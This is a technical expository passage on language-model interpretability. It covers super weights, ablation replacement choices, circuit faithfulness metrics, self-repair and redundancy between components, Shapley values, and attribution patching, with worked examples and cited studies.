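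Removing a super weight shifts the model's output probability towards very common tokens. Yu and colleagues gave Llama-7B the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%.

### Which models have them

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) examined whether these findings hold across texts and models. Yu and colleagues had located super weights with a single prompt, so Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine positions recurred in all 1,000 samples, and 13 in at least half, so the positions depend on the model rather than on a particular prompt. Recurring in every sample doesn't make a weight critical,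 however. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, and those are the two the study removed.

The study set the published super weights of five models to zero. ARC-Easy consists of science questions with four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
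| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Without these two weights, OLMo-7B can no longer write text, but it still answers most of the questions correctly. This is possible because the test counts the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, and the perplexity of all four options can rise enormously without changing their order. Whether the two weights are "essential" to OLMo-7B therefore depends on which measure one uses.

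Subramanian and colleagues also removed the two weights with the largest absolute values in each of five other models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B) and found no measurable effect. Qwen's largest weights are bigger than OLMo-1B's (1.20 against 0.83), so size alone doesn't identify a super weight.

The study also concludes that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs". The magnitude test can't establish that, because it may have missed the critical weights. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set the massive activations to zero in many models. Perplexity rose from 9.07 to 6,249 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B, so both models depend on extreme values. In Gemma-2-9B it rose only from 6.38 to 7.09, and OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. The conclusion is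 probably right for some models, but not for all five in which the magnitude test found nothing.

Other small sets of weights can be critical. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, ranked the weights of Llama-3.2-3B by weight times gradient. Removing about 1,500 weights from the extremes of the ranking brought performance close to zero on most of their tests, while removing the same number chosen by size or gradient alone did far less damage. Most of the weights chosen by weight times gradient were in the last layers, which suggests a different weakness from the spike that starts in an early MLP block.

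### Training only the super weights

If a model depends so heavily on a few weights, one might expect them to be good ones to adjust when teaching it a task. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by training chosen weights on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions while freezing everything else. The results for OLMo-1B on separate test questions were:

| What they trained | Number of trained values | Accuracy |
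|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Super weights and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% |

LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. Here it improved the model while leaving the super weights untouched. Training only the super weights lowered the model's accuracy to about chance, and did the same to OLMo-7B, which fell to about 26%. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, training 1,000 super weights lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy from 61.6% to 50.7%, again about chance. Training a few thousand scattered weights can work, as it did with random positions that excluded the super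 weights. So even if removing a weight harms the model, training that weight alone may not help.

The random control is a single run on one model, although ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap between 64% and 26%. A more serious problem is that the meaning of "super weights" in this table is unclear. In the study's description of its methods, the trained weights are the largest ones, but its limitations section names the positions that Yu and colleagues found from spikes. That list has two entries for OLMo-1B, so a set of 100 or 4,096 must consist mostly of other weights. The experiment may therefore compare large weights with random ones, and it doesn't separate the effect of changing the two true super weights from that of changing the rest.

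Subramanian and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to prove, a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, then a large gradient and a large update. This fits poorly with their training algorithm, AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a larger gradient doesn't necessarily mean a larger step. A simpler possibility is that the same change to a weight has a larger effect when the neuron's activation is larger. The trained super weights changed by about 8% on average, or roughly 0.017. That change adds 17 to the residual stream if the neuron's activation is 1,000, but only 0.0017 if the activation is 0.1.

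### What such a weight explains

A super weight is necessary for nearly everything the model writes, so finding one reveals little about how the model produces any particular output. Like the neurons that Yavuz zeroed in the capital-city test, a super weight doesn't explain why the model answers "Paris" and not "Stockholm".

This also weakens the idea that such weights form a region for language. The damage extended to every language Zhao and colleagues tested, as one would expect from a fault that disrupts the whole computation. Entry 2100 may matter because it holds a constant that later layers rely on, but the evidence for this is incomplete because the weight they changed acts two layers before the massive activations appear. The accuracy OLMo-7B retained also suggests that a model can lose the ability to write while keeping much of what it needs to recognise a correct answer.

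A super weight is necessary only while the other weights stay fixed. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to one row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without recreating the original weight.

Models can also learn to do without the extreme values when trained from scratch. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with seven billion weights using different forms of normalisation. With the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Adding a second normalisation after each block reduced the largest activation to 520 and the perplexity to 9.8. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that acts on each entry separately reduced the largest activation to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. Attention sinks remained in both redesigned models, so the heads were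 creating a default position in another way.

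## Removing a part and measuring the change

A part can look essential when researchers replace its value with zero but irrelevant when they replace it with an average, as happened with the massive activations in LLaMA-2-13B. Researchers who measure importance by removal therefore have to specify the replacement.

Researchers use the word ablation for replacing a part's value with one that carries no information about the input. They measure the part's importance as a performance gap:

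Δ = P(altered model) − P(intact model)

Here P is the average loss over the inputs of some task. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compute this loss against the intact model's own predictions instead of the correct answers. Their loss is the KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) is the probability that the intact model gives to token y, and q(y) is the probability after the alteration. The divergence is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise, so Δ can't be negative. With correct answers as the standard it can be, because some parts make a model worse at a particular task.

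### What to put in the part's place

Let A(x) be the value a part takes on input x. Suppose a neuron is 6 on half of a task's inputs and 4 on the other half, and it alone determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no". At 6 the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, at 4 a probability of 0.1, and the log-odds of "yes" change linearly with the neuron's value. The gap then depends on the replacement:

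| Replacement | Value that replaces A(x) | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.17 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the average over the task's inputs | 0.37 |
| Resampling | A(X′), with X′ a random other input | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), with π(x) an edited copy of x | 1.76 |
| Optimal | a*, the constant a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))] | 0.37 |

In the last row, M(X) is the intact model's output, M_A(X, a) is its output when we overwrite the part's value with a, and L is the loss.

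Zero is the simplest replacement value. Every attention head and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so zeroing that output is the same as deleting the component (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). Mean ablation is the same as replacing the component with a constant vector. Zero may be far from any value the part normally takes, though. In the example, zeroing the part makes the model almost certain of "no", which is wrong for half of the inputs.

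Resampling always inserts a value that the neuron takes on some input. Half the time that value comes from the same kind of input and changes nothing; otherwise it reverses the answer. A counterfactual input keeps most of the original text and changes only what the task depends on. In the table, the edit always turns a "yes" input into a "no" input or the reverse, so the replacement value is always wrong. Because the replacement depends on x, it can still carry information about x. Li and Janson therefore call this a partial ablation, in contrast to total ablations, whose replacement is independent of the input. A variant, the counterfactual mean, averages the part's value over the edited inputs.

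Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation. There is no general formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does this for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate data no longer improves. In the example, the mean is optimal. It is also optimal if the output is linear in the part's value and the loss is a squared distance, but neither condition holds for the predictions of a real language model.

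### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement can raise the loss by removing information the model was using, which Li and Janson call deletion, or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. The false information may lead the model to treat the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with what other parts carry and produce activations unlike any that occurred in training.

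Without the neuron, the model in the example does best by giving "yes" and "no" equal probability, which raises the loss by 0.37. Deletion accounts for that part of the zero-ablation gap, and spoofing accounts for the other 4.80.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap than optimal ablation. Let g(a) be the average loss over the task when the part is set to the constant value a. Optimal ablation uses the value a* that minimizes g. If another method draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, its average loss is the average of g(a) over the values it draws, which can't be lower than g(a*). Zero and mean ablation are special cases that always draw the same value.

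The constant a* carries no more information about the input than another total ablation's replacement does, so the difference between their gaps can't come from lost information. The optimal gap may still measure more than deletion. Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible value of a part may give later layers false information. They also acknowledge that the constant might activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but spare parts seem to be common in language models. A constant can also carry information about the task as a whole. If the answer to every prompt is "Paris", a constant can supply it, and the part that normally does so will look unimportant.

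Many researchers describe the problem differently, as activations leaving the range that the model produces naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods often cause this, and that it can be harmless or harmful. Li and Janson argue that checking for this is the wrong test for internal parts. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. A natural value can also still spoof, as resampling does in the example.

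Whether we should count a missing constant as spoofing depends partly on what we want to explain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights encode a known program. One of its connections matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. These are the same in every input, so they survive resampling but not zeroing. An earlier study had included this connection in the correct answer but tested search methods that use resampling, and it concluded that the methods fell short. When Miller and colleagues changed the correct answer to match resampling, all three methods found it perfectly.

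### The indirect-object task

Li and Janson compared the replacements on GPT-2 small using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The prompts are sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the correct next word is the name that has appeared only once, here "John". The counterfactual prompts use three different names, so neither of the first two is the right answer. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

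GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 in turn:

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
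| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about 89% of the zero-ablation gap is spoofing. The missing attention sinks of the previous section don't explain this, because Li and Janson left the values at the first position unchanged. The choice of replacement changes the ranking of the components as well as the size of the effects. The optimal and counterfactual gaps are similar for the median component, but their averages differ by a factor of eight, so the counterfactual gap must be far larger than the optimal gap for a few components.

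The correlations show which methods agree with counterfactual ablation, but not which is right. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard because it disturbs the text so little, and they consider it the best of the earlier methods at isolating deletion. Their comparison with a second task supports the reasoning about spoofing. In that task, the model completes sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Its prompts differ only in the subject and the years, and resampling does relatively little damage. The IOI prompts come from several templates, so resampling often inserts a value from an unrelated word and does more damage.

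Good counterfactuals are also hard to write for many tasks. If we add "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of", every later word moves one position, and the two prompts' activations no longer line up. Comparing two prompts also doesn't reveal the parts that handle what they share, as in the earlier example of Merkel and Biden. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) avoided this by using mean ablation, which can reveal the parts that copy a variable name even when both prompts contain the same name.

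### Removing a set, or keeping only that set

Researchers often want to test a circuit, a small set of parts that they propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. They can ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears, or ablate everything else and see whether it remains. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these definitions:

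Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a performance measure averaged over the task, such as the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, M∖C is the model without the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

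For example, suppose the logit difference is 4.4 in the full model, 0.4 with everything ablated, 3.6 with everything except the circuit ablated, and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated. The faithfulness is (3.6 − 0.4) / (4.4 − 0.4) = 0.8, and the completeness is (1.2 − 0.4) / (4.4 − 0.4) = 0.2.

A set of neurons can have the ideal value on one score and fail on the other. In the OR network from the first section, let m be the output when the input is 1. Neuron A alone has a faithfulness of 1, because it can produce the output, but its completeness is also 1, because B produces the output without it. In the AND network, A alone scores 0 on both. A and B together have the ideal faithfulness of 1 and completeness of 0 in both networks. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a real case resembling A in the OR network. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, one set of attention heads preserved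 performance well when all the other heads were set to zero, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the model had redundant heads, or that zeroing the others removed some that interfered.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the ablated parts pushed the output away from the right answer. It also depends on how one averages across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. With a baseline of zero, dividing the averages gives 89%, but averaging the two ratios gives 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in a well-known, hand-traced IOI circuit of 26 attention heads. The recovered share of the logit difference varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

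A finer test is to ablate individual connections, or edges. This replaces what one component passes to one later component and leaves the first component's other connections unchanged. Li and Janson count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. They searched for circuits of 1,000 edges that come closest to the full model on IOI, with all other edges ablated. The remaining gap between the circuit and the full model was 32% smaller with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than with mean ablation and 88% smaller than with resample ablation.

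The hand-traced IOI circuit also looked better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% smaller. Under the other replacements, the search found circuits with fewer edges and gaps 84–85% smaller than the hand-traced circuit's. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation because they assume that careful manual work had found the important parts. If the hand-traced circuit is missing something important, the result could instead mean that optimal ablation is too lenient.

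### Whether findings survive a different replacement

Large effects usually appear whichever value replaces the removed part. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. It replaced the outputs of the attention heads it had identified as responsible with zero, the mean or a separate value for each prompt. With each replacement, the model gave the ordinary sum in every case. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first layer's MLP block is the most important group for recalling facts whether one swaps, zeroes or averages its values, although the size of the effect varies.

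Some results for neurons also hold when the replacement value changes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the highest attribution scores for each domain of tasks. Its main experiments used counterfactual values, but zeroing the neurons still clearly separated the effects on a domain's own tasks from the effects on other tasks. For one domain, accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points on its own tasks and by 0.7 on the others.

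In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation to study whether circuits are specific to a task, then repeated the study with mean ablation. Across 180 combinations of model and tasks, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of whole components, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits of neurons, depending on how they chose the neurons. The general conclusions held, but some individual estimates changed. One such estimate is the necessity score, which is the extra accuracy lost when the circuit is removed rather than random parts, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, the neuron circuits found by one method had a necessity score of 0.49 with zero ablation and 0.36 with mean ablation.

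Faithfulness scores are much less stable. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored four IOI circuits for GPT-2 small, the hand-traced one and three from automated searches:

| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-traced, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
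| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

With resampling, the Edge Pruning circuit is almost perfect and the hand-traced one is the worst. With the mean, the Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from 1. The study's main finding, that the circuits reproduce the model's correct answers far better than its mistakes, was more robust on this task. The hand-traced circuit matched at least 91% of the correct answers under every replacement, but only 15% of the mistakes with the mean, 41% with resampling and 10% with optimal constants. On a second task, predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, the gap between correct answers and mistakes depended on the replacement. For the hand-traced circuit, it fell from 41 percentage points with the mean to 8 with resampling, mostly because the circuit reproduced fewer correct answers.

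A circuit found with one type of replacement value can also fail completely when tested with another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tested the resulting circuits with counterfactual values. When tested with mean values instead, its circuits for the Python task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, although one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The study suggests that the choice of replacement value matters more for smaller circuits, because testing them requires replacing more of the model.

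Small differences deserve the most suspicion, because they may come from the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted circuits for copying a repeated sequence, using prompts made of rare or common tokens. With resampling, edges selected for only one frequency range helped 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more on that range than on the others, and this advantage was statistically significant in all five models. With mean ablation it was not significant in any of them, and with zero ablation it was at most 1.2 points. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence, because zero ablation brought the larger models' circuits close to chance and left little room for a difference. Mean ablation kept the circuits working better, so its null result is a stronger reason to think that the apparent specialisation came from resampling.

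## Redundancy and compensation between parts

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, removing one part can be misleading because the remaining parts may compensate for it. Someone who removed the OR network's neurons one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters, although the network fails when both are removed.

### Single units in image classifiers

Many early studies of image networks looked for class-selective units, such as one that is active mostly for cats, and assumed that these did the important work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by scoring each unit's selectivity as

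(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. They then set each unit to zero and measured the loss on test images. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for CIFAR-10, so selective units were no more important than others.

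Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As the researchers removed more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks of one design trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. The researchers suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing units at random is more likely to affect something in use.

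Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing selective units did tend to cause larger losses in the worst-affected class, so the two studies are compatible.

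Most classes still relied on several units. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reported that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all. Removing units one at a time can't show whether the last group is unused, like C in the toy networks, or duplicated, like A in the OR network.

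### Later layers that make up for a removal

Removing a component from a language model may also change how the remaining parts behave. Researchers detect this by comparing the component's direct and total effects on a token's logit. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the logit without passing through later layers. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let every later layer respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the ablation also deprives later layers of input.

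McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most layers of a seven-billion-parameter model. They used 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer by resampling, a later attention layer often increased its direct effect, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks also compensated. These blocks normally lower the logit of the model's top token, but they lowered it less once the attention output promoting that token was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing this kind of backup.

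Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, and measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

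Some self-repair is just a result of normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, which lowers the divisor in the final normalisation step from S to S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

For example, suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S is 2% larger than S′. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, even though no other head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

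Neurons that partly cancel a head's output also cause self-repair. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP block, but these neurons vary by prompt. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

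They also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Without that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. As evidence, they report that the backup heads for the indirect-object task begin copying names when given the residual stream that the usual heads read. However, heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have backups.

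### Backups and counterweights

A later part that appears to compensate may have switched on because of the removal, or it may have been opposing the removed part all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for the second explanation. They asked four chat models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of this signal instead of only removing it. At λ = 1 each neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value for a matched statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two.

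If a later part switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found roughly straight lines,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the later part's contribution to the correct verdict and "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of 81 later parts. It was negative for 52 of them, which they call counterweights: the stronger the signal, the more these parts oppose it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each part's range.

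This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but it covers a single task and only parts selected because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. The intermediate points also don't rule out other smooth curves, a limitation stated in the study. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law.

Parts of a network also often oppose each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer partly cancels the output of the one before it in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). Amplifying one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more. However, GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, even though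 its backup heads are the best-documented case of self-repair, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't explain all self-repair.

### Why single effects do not add up

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads do most of the copying of the correct name in the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed all three, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found a much larger discrepancy in models trained to reverse or sort sequences, where removing a set of early-layer components together did 14 times the damage predicted from removing them separately.

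A small effect therefore doesn't show that a part is unused. For two parts, the discrepancy is the interaction

I_AB = Δ_AB − Δ_A − Δ_B

where Δ is the damage from removing the parts named. In the OR network it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and in the AND network it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive interaction suggests redundancy, and a negative one suggests that the parts depend on each other. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of patching a set of parts equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group in the set.

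These terms can even make a larger removal less harmful than a smaller one. In tests on GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the hand-traced circuit did. Some of the remaining heads presumably push the output towards the wrong name when only the circuit is removed.

Redundant parts may tend to lie close together. On the same task, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* found that OR gates usually connect functions in nearby layers, while the inputs to AND gates almost always come from different functions.

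### Averaging over every order of removal

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, takes interactions into account by removing parts in every possible order. One removes all the parts one after another, records how much performance each removal costs, and averages each part's cost over all the orders:

φ_i = average over orders of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

Here V is performance and S is the set of parts that remain after removing part i. For the toy networks with an input of 1, the costs are:

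| Order of removal | OR: cost of A | OR: cost of B | AND: cost of A | AND: cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Removing C doesn't change the output wherever it comes in the order, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value therefore distinguishes A from C in the OR network, which removing one neuron at a time can't do. But A and B each get one half in both networks, so the value doesn't distinguish redundancy from joint dependence. With two parts, it equals the effect of removing one part alone plus half the interaction, which is 0 + ½ in the OR network and 1 − ½ in the other. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) makes the related point that interaction scores for input features can't separate redundant from joint contributions when they reduce both to one number.

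Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated these values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs. They removed a filter by replacing its output with its mean. Since they couldn't try every order of removal, they sampled random ones and stopped each sequence once performance was close to zero. They also concentrated the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain.

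Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. The top filters are therefore necessary as a set, but these results don't show whether any of them duplicate each other.

### Removing parts together

Testing pairs distinguishes the OR network from the AND network, but the number of tests grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 100 billion. Researchers therefore test pairs only among parts that already look important. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured 184 pairs drawn from the top 30 neurons of Llama-3.2-3B. The summed interactions had a correlation of only 0.20 with the shortfall in the single-neuron effects, and the study concluded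 that adding up single scores is a reasonable first approximation. But it used only 16 prompts, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

Testing pairs can also miss redundancy. If three neurons each suffice to produce an output, removing any one or two of them doesn't change it, and every pairwise interaction is zero. Researchers would have to remove all three to see that they matter. Testing every subset of n parts takes 2ⁿ runs, so researchers need some way to choose which groups to remove. Some methods for splitting weights into components search for the most damaging combination rather than testing them all.

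Gong and colleagues start from a set of parts already known to matter. They remove that set, ablate each remaining head in turn, and rank the heads by how much the removal increased their effects. This takes two runs per head, plus two shared ones. With the three name-copying heads removed, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. The method worked less well beyond this documented case, and its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12 across twelve tests covering four kinds of head.

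Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, group neurons without needing a known starting set. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, recorded the neurons with the highest attribution scores for each prompt, and grouped those that repeatedly appeared together. One group has six neurons in six different layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Zeroing any one of them does almost no damage. Zeroing all six changes the model's preferred continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Across prompts ending in "an", it produces a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the intact model's predictions.

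Shilov and colleagues also kept these six neurons, plus four that score highly on many kinds of prompt, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053, so the six are close to sufficient within those layers if the other four and the rest of the model are intact. Keeping only the four gave a divergence of 3.15, which is lower than when only the six were zeroed. Few predictions depend on groups this clear. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of one or more layers.

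## Estimating the effect of every neuron from gradients

Shilov and colleagues could search ten million prompts for groups of neurons because they used attribution scores, which estimate the effect of every neuron from gradients, instead of ablating each neuron on each prompt.

Measuring the effects directly takes a separate run of the model for each neuron at each token position, because a neuron can matter at one position and not at another. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Direct testing is slow even for Pythia-1b, a model with a billion weights. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) report that one ablation test of it takes one to two seconds on a single GPU. Testing each of its 131,072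 MLP neurons at one position would take between one and a half and three days, while scoring them all from gradients took about 40 seconds.

### Attribution patching

Suppose a neuron has the activation v on a prompt and v′ on a counterfactual prompt. Attribution patching estimates what would happen to a performance measure m, such as the logit difference, if v′ replaced v:

Δm ≈ (v′ − v) · ∂m/∂v

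Two forward runs give the activations v and v′ for every neuron, and one backward pass gives every gradient. If a neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0.5 and its gradient is 0.4, the estimated change in the logit difference is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. This is the weight-times-gradient score from pruning, applied to activations instead of weights. Many researchers reverse the sign so that a positive score means the neuron supports the output.

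The estimate is exact only if the slope is constant from v to v′. It can fail badly when an output is saturated, meaning that small changes in v no longer affect it.

### Integrated gradients

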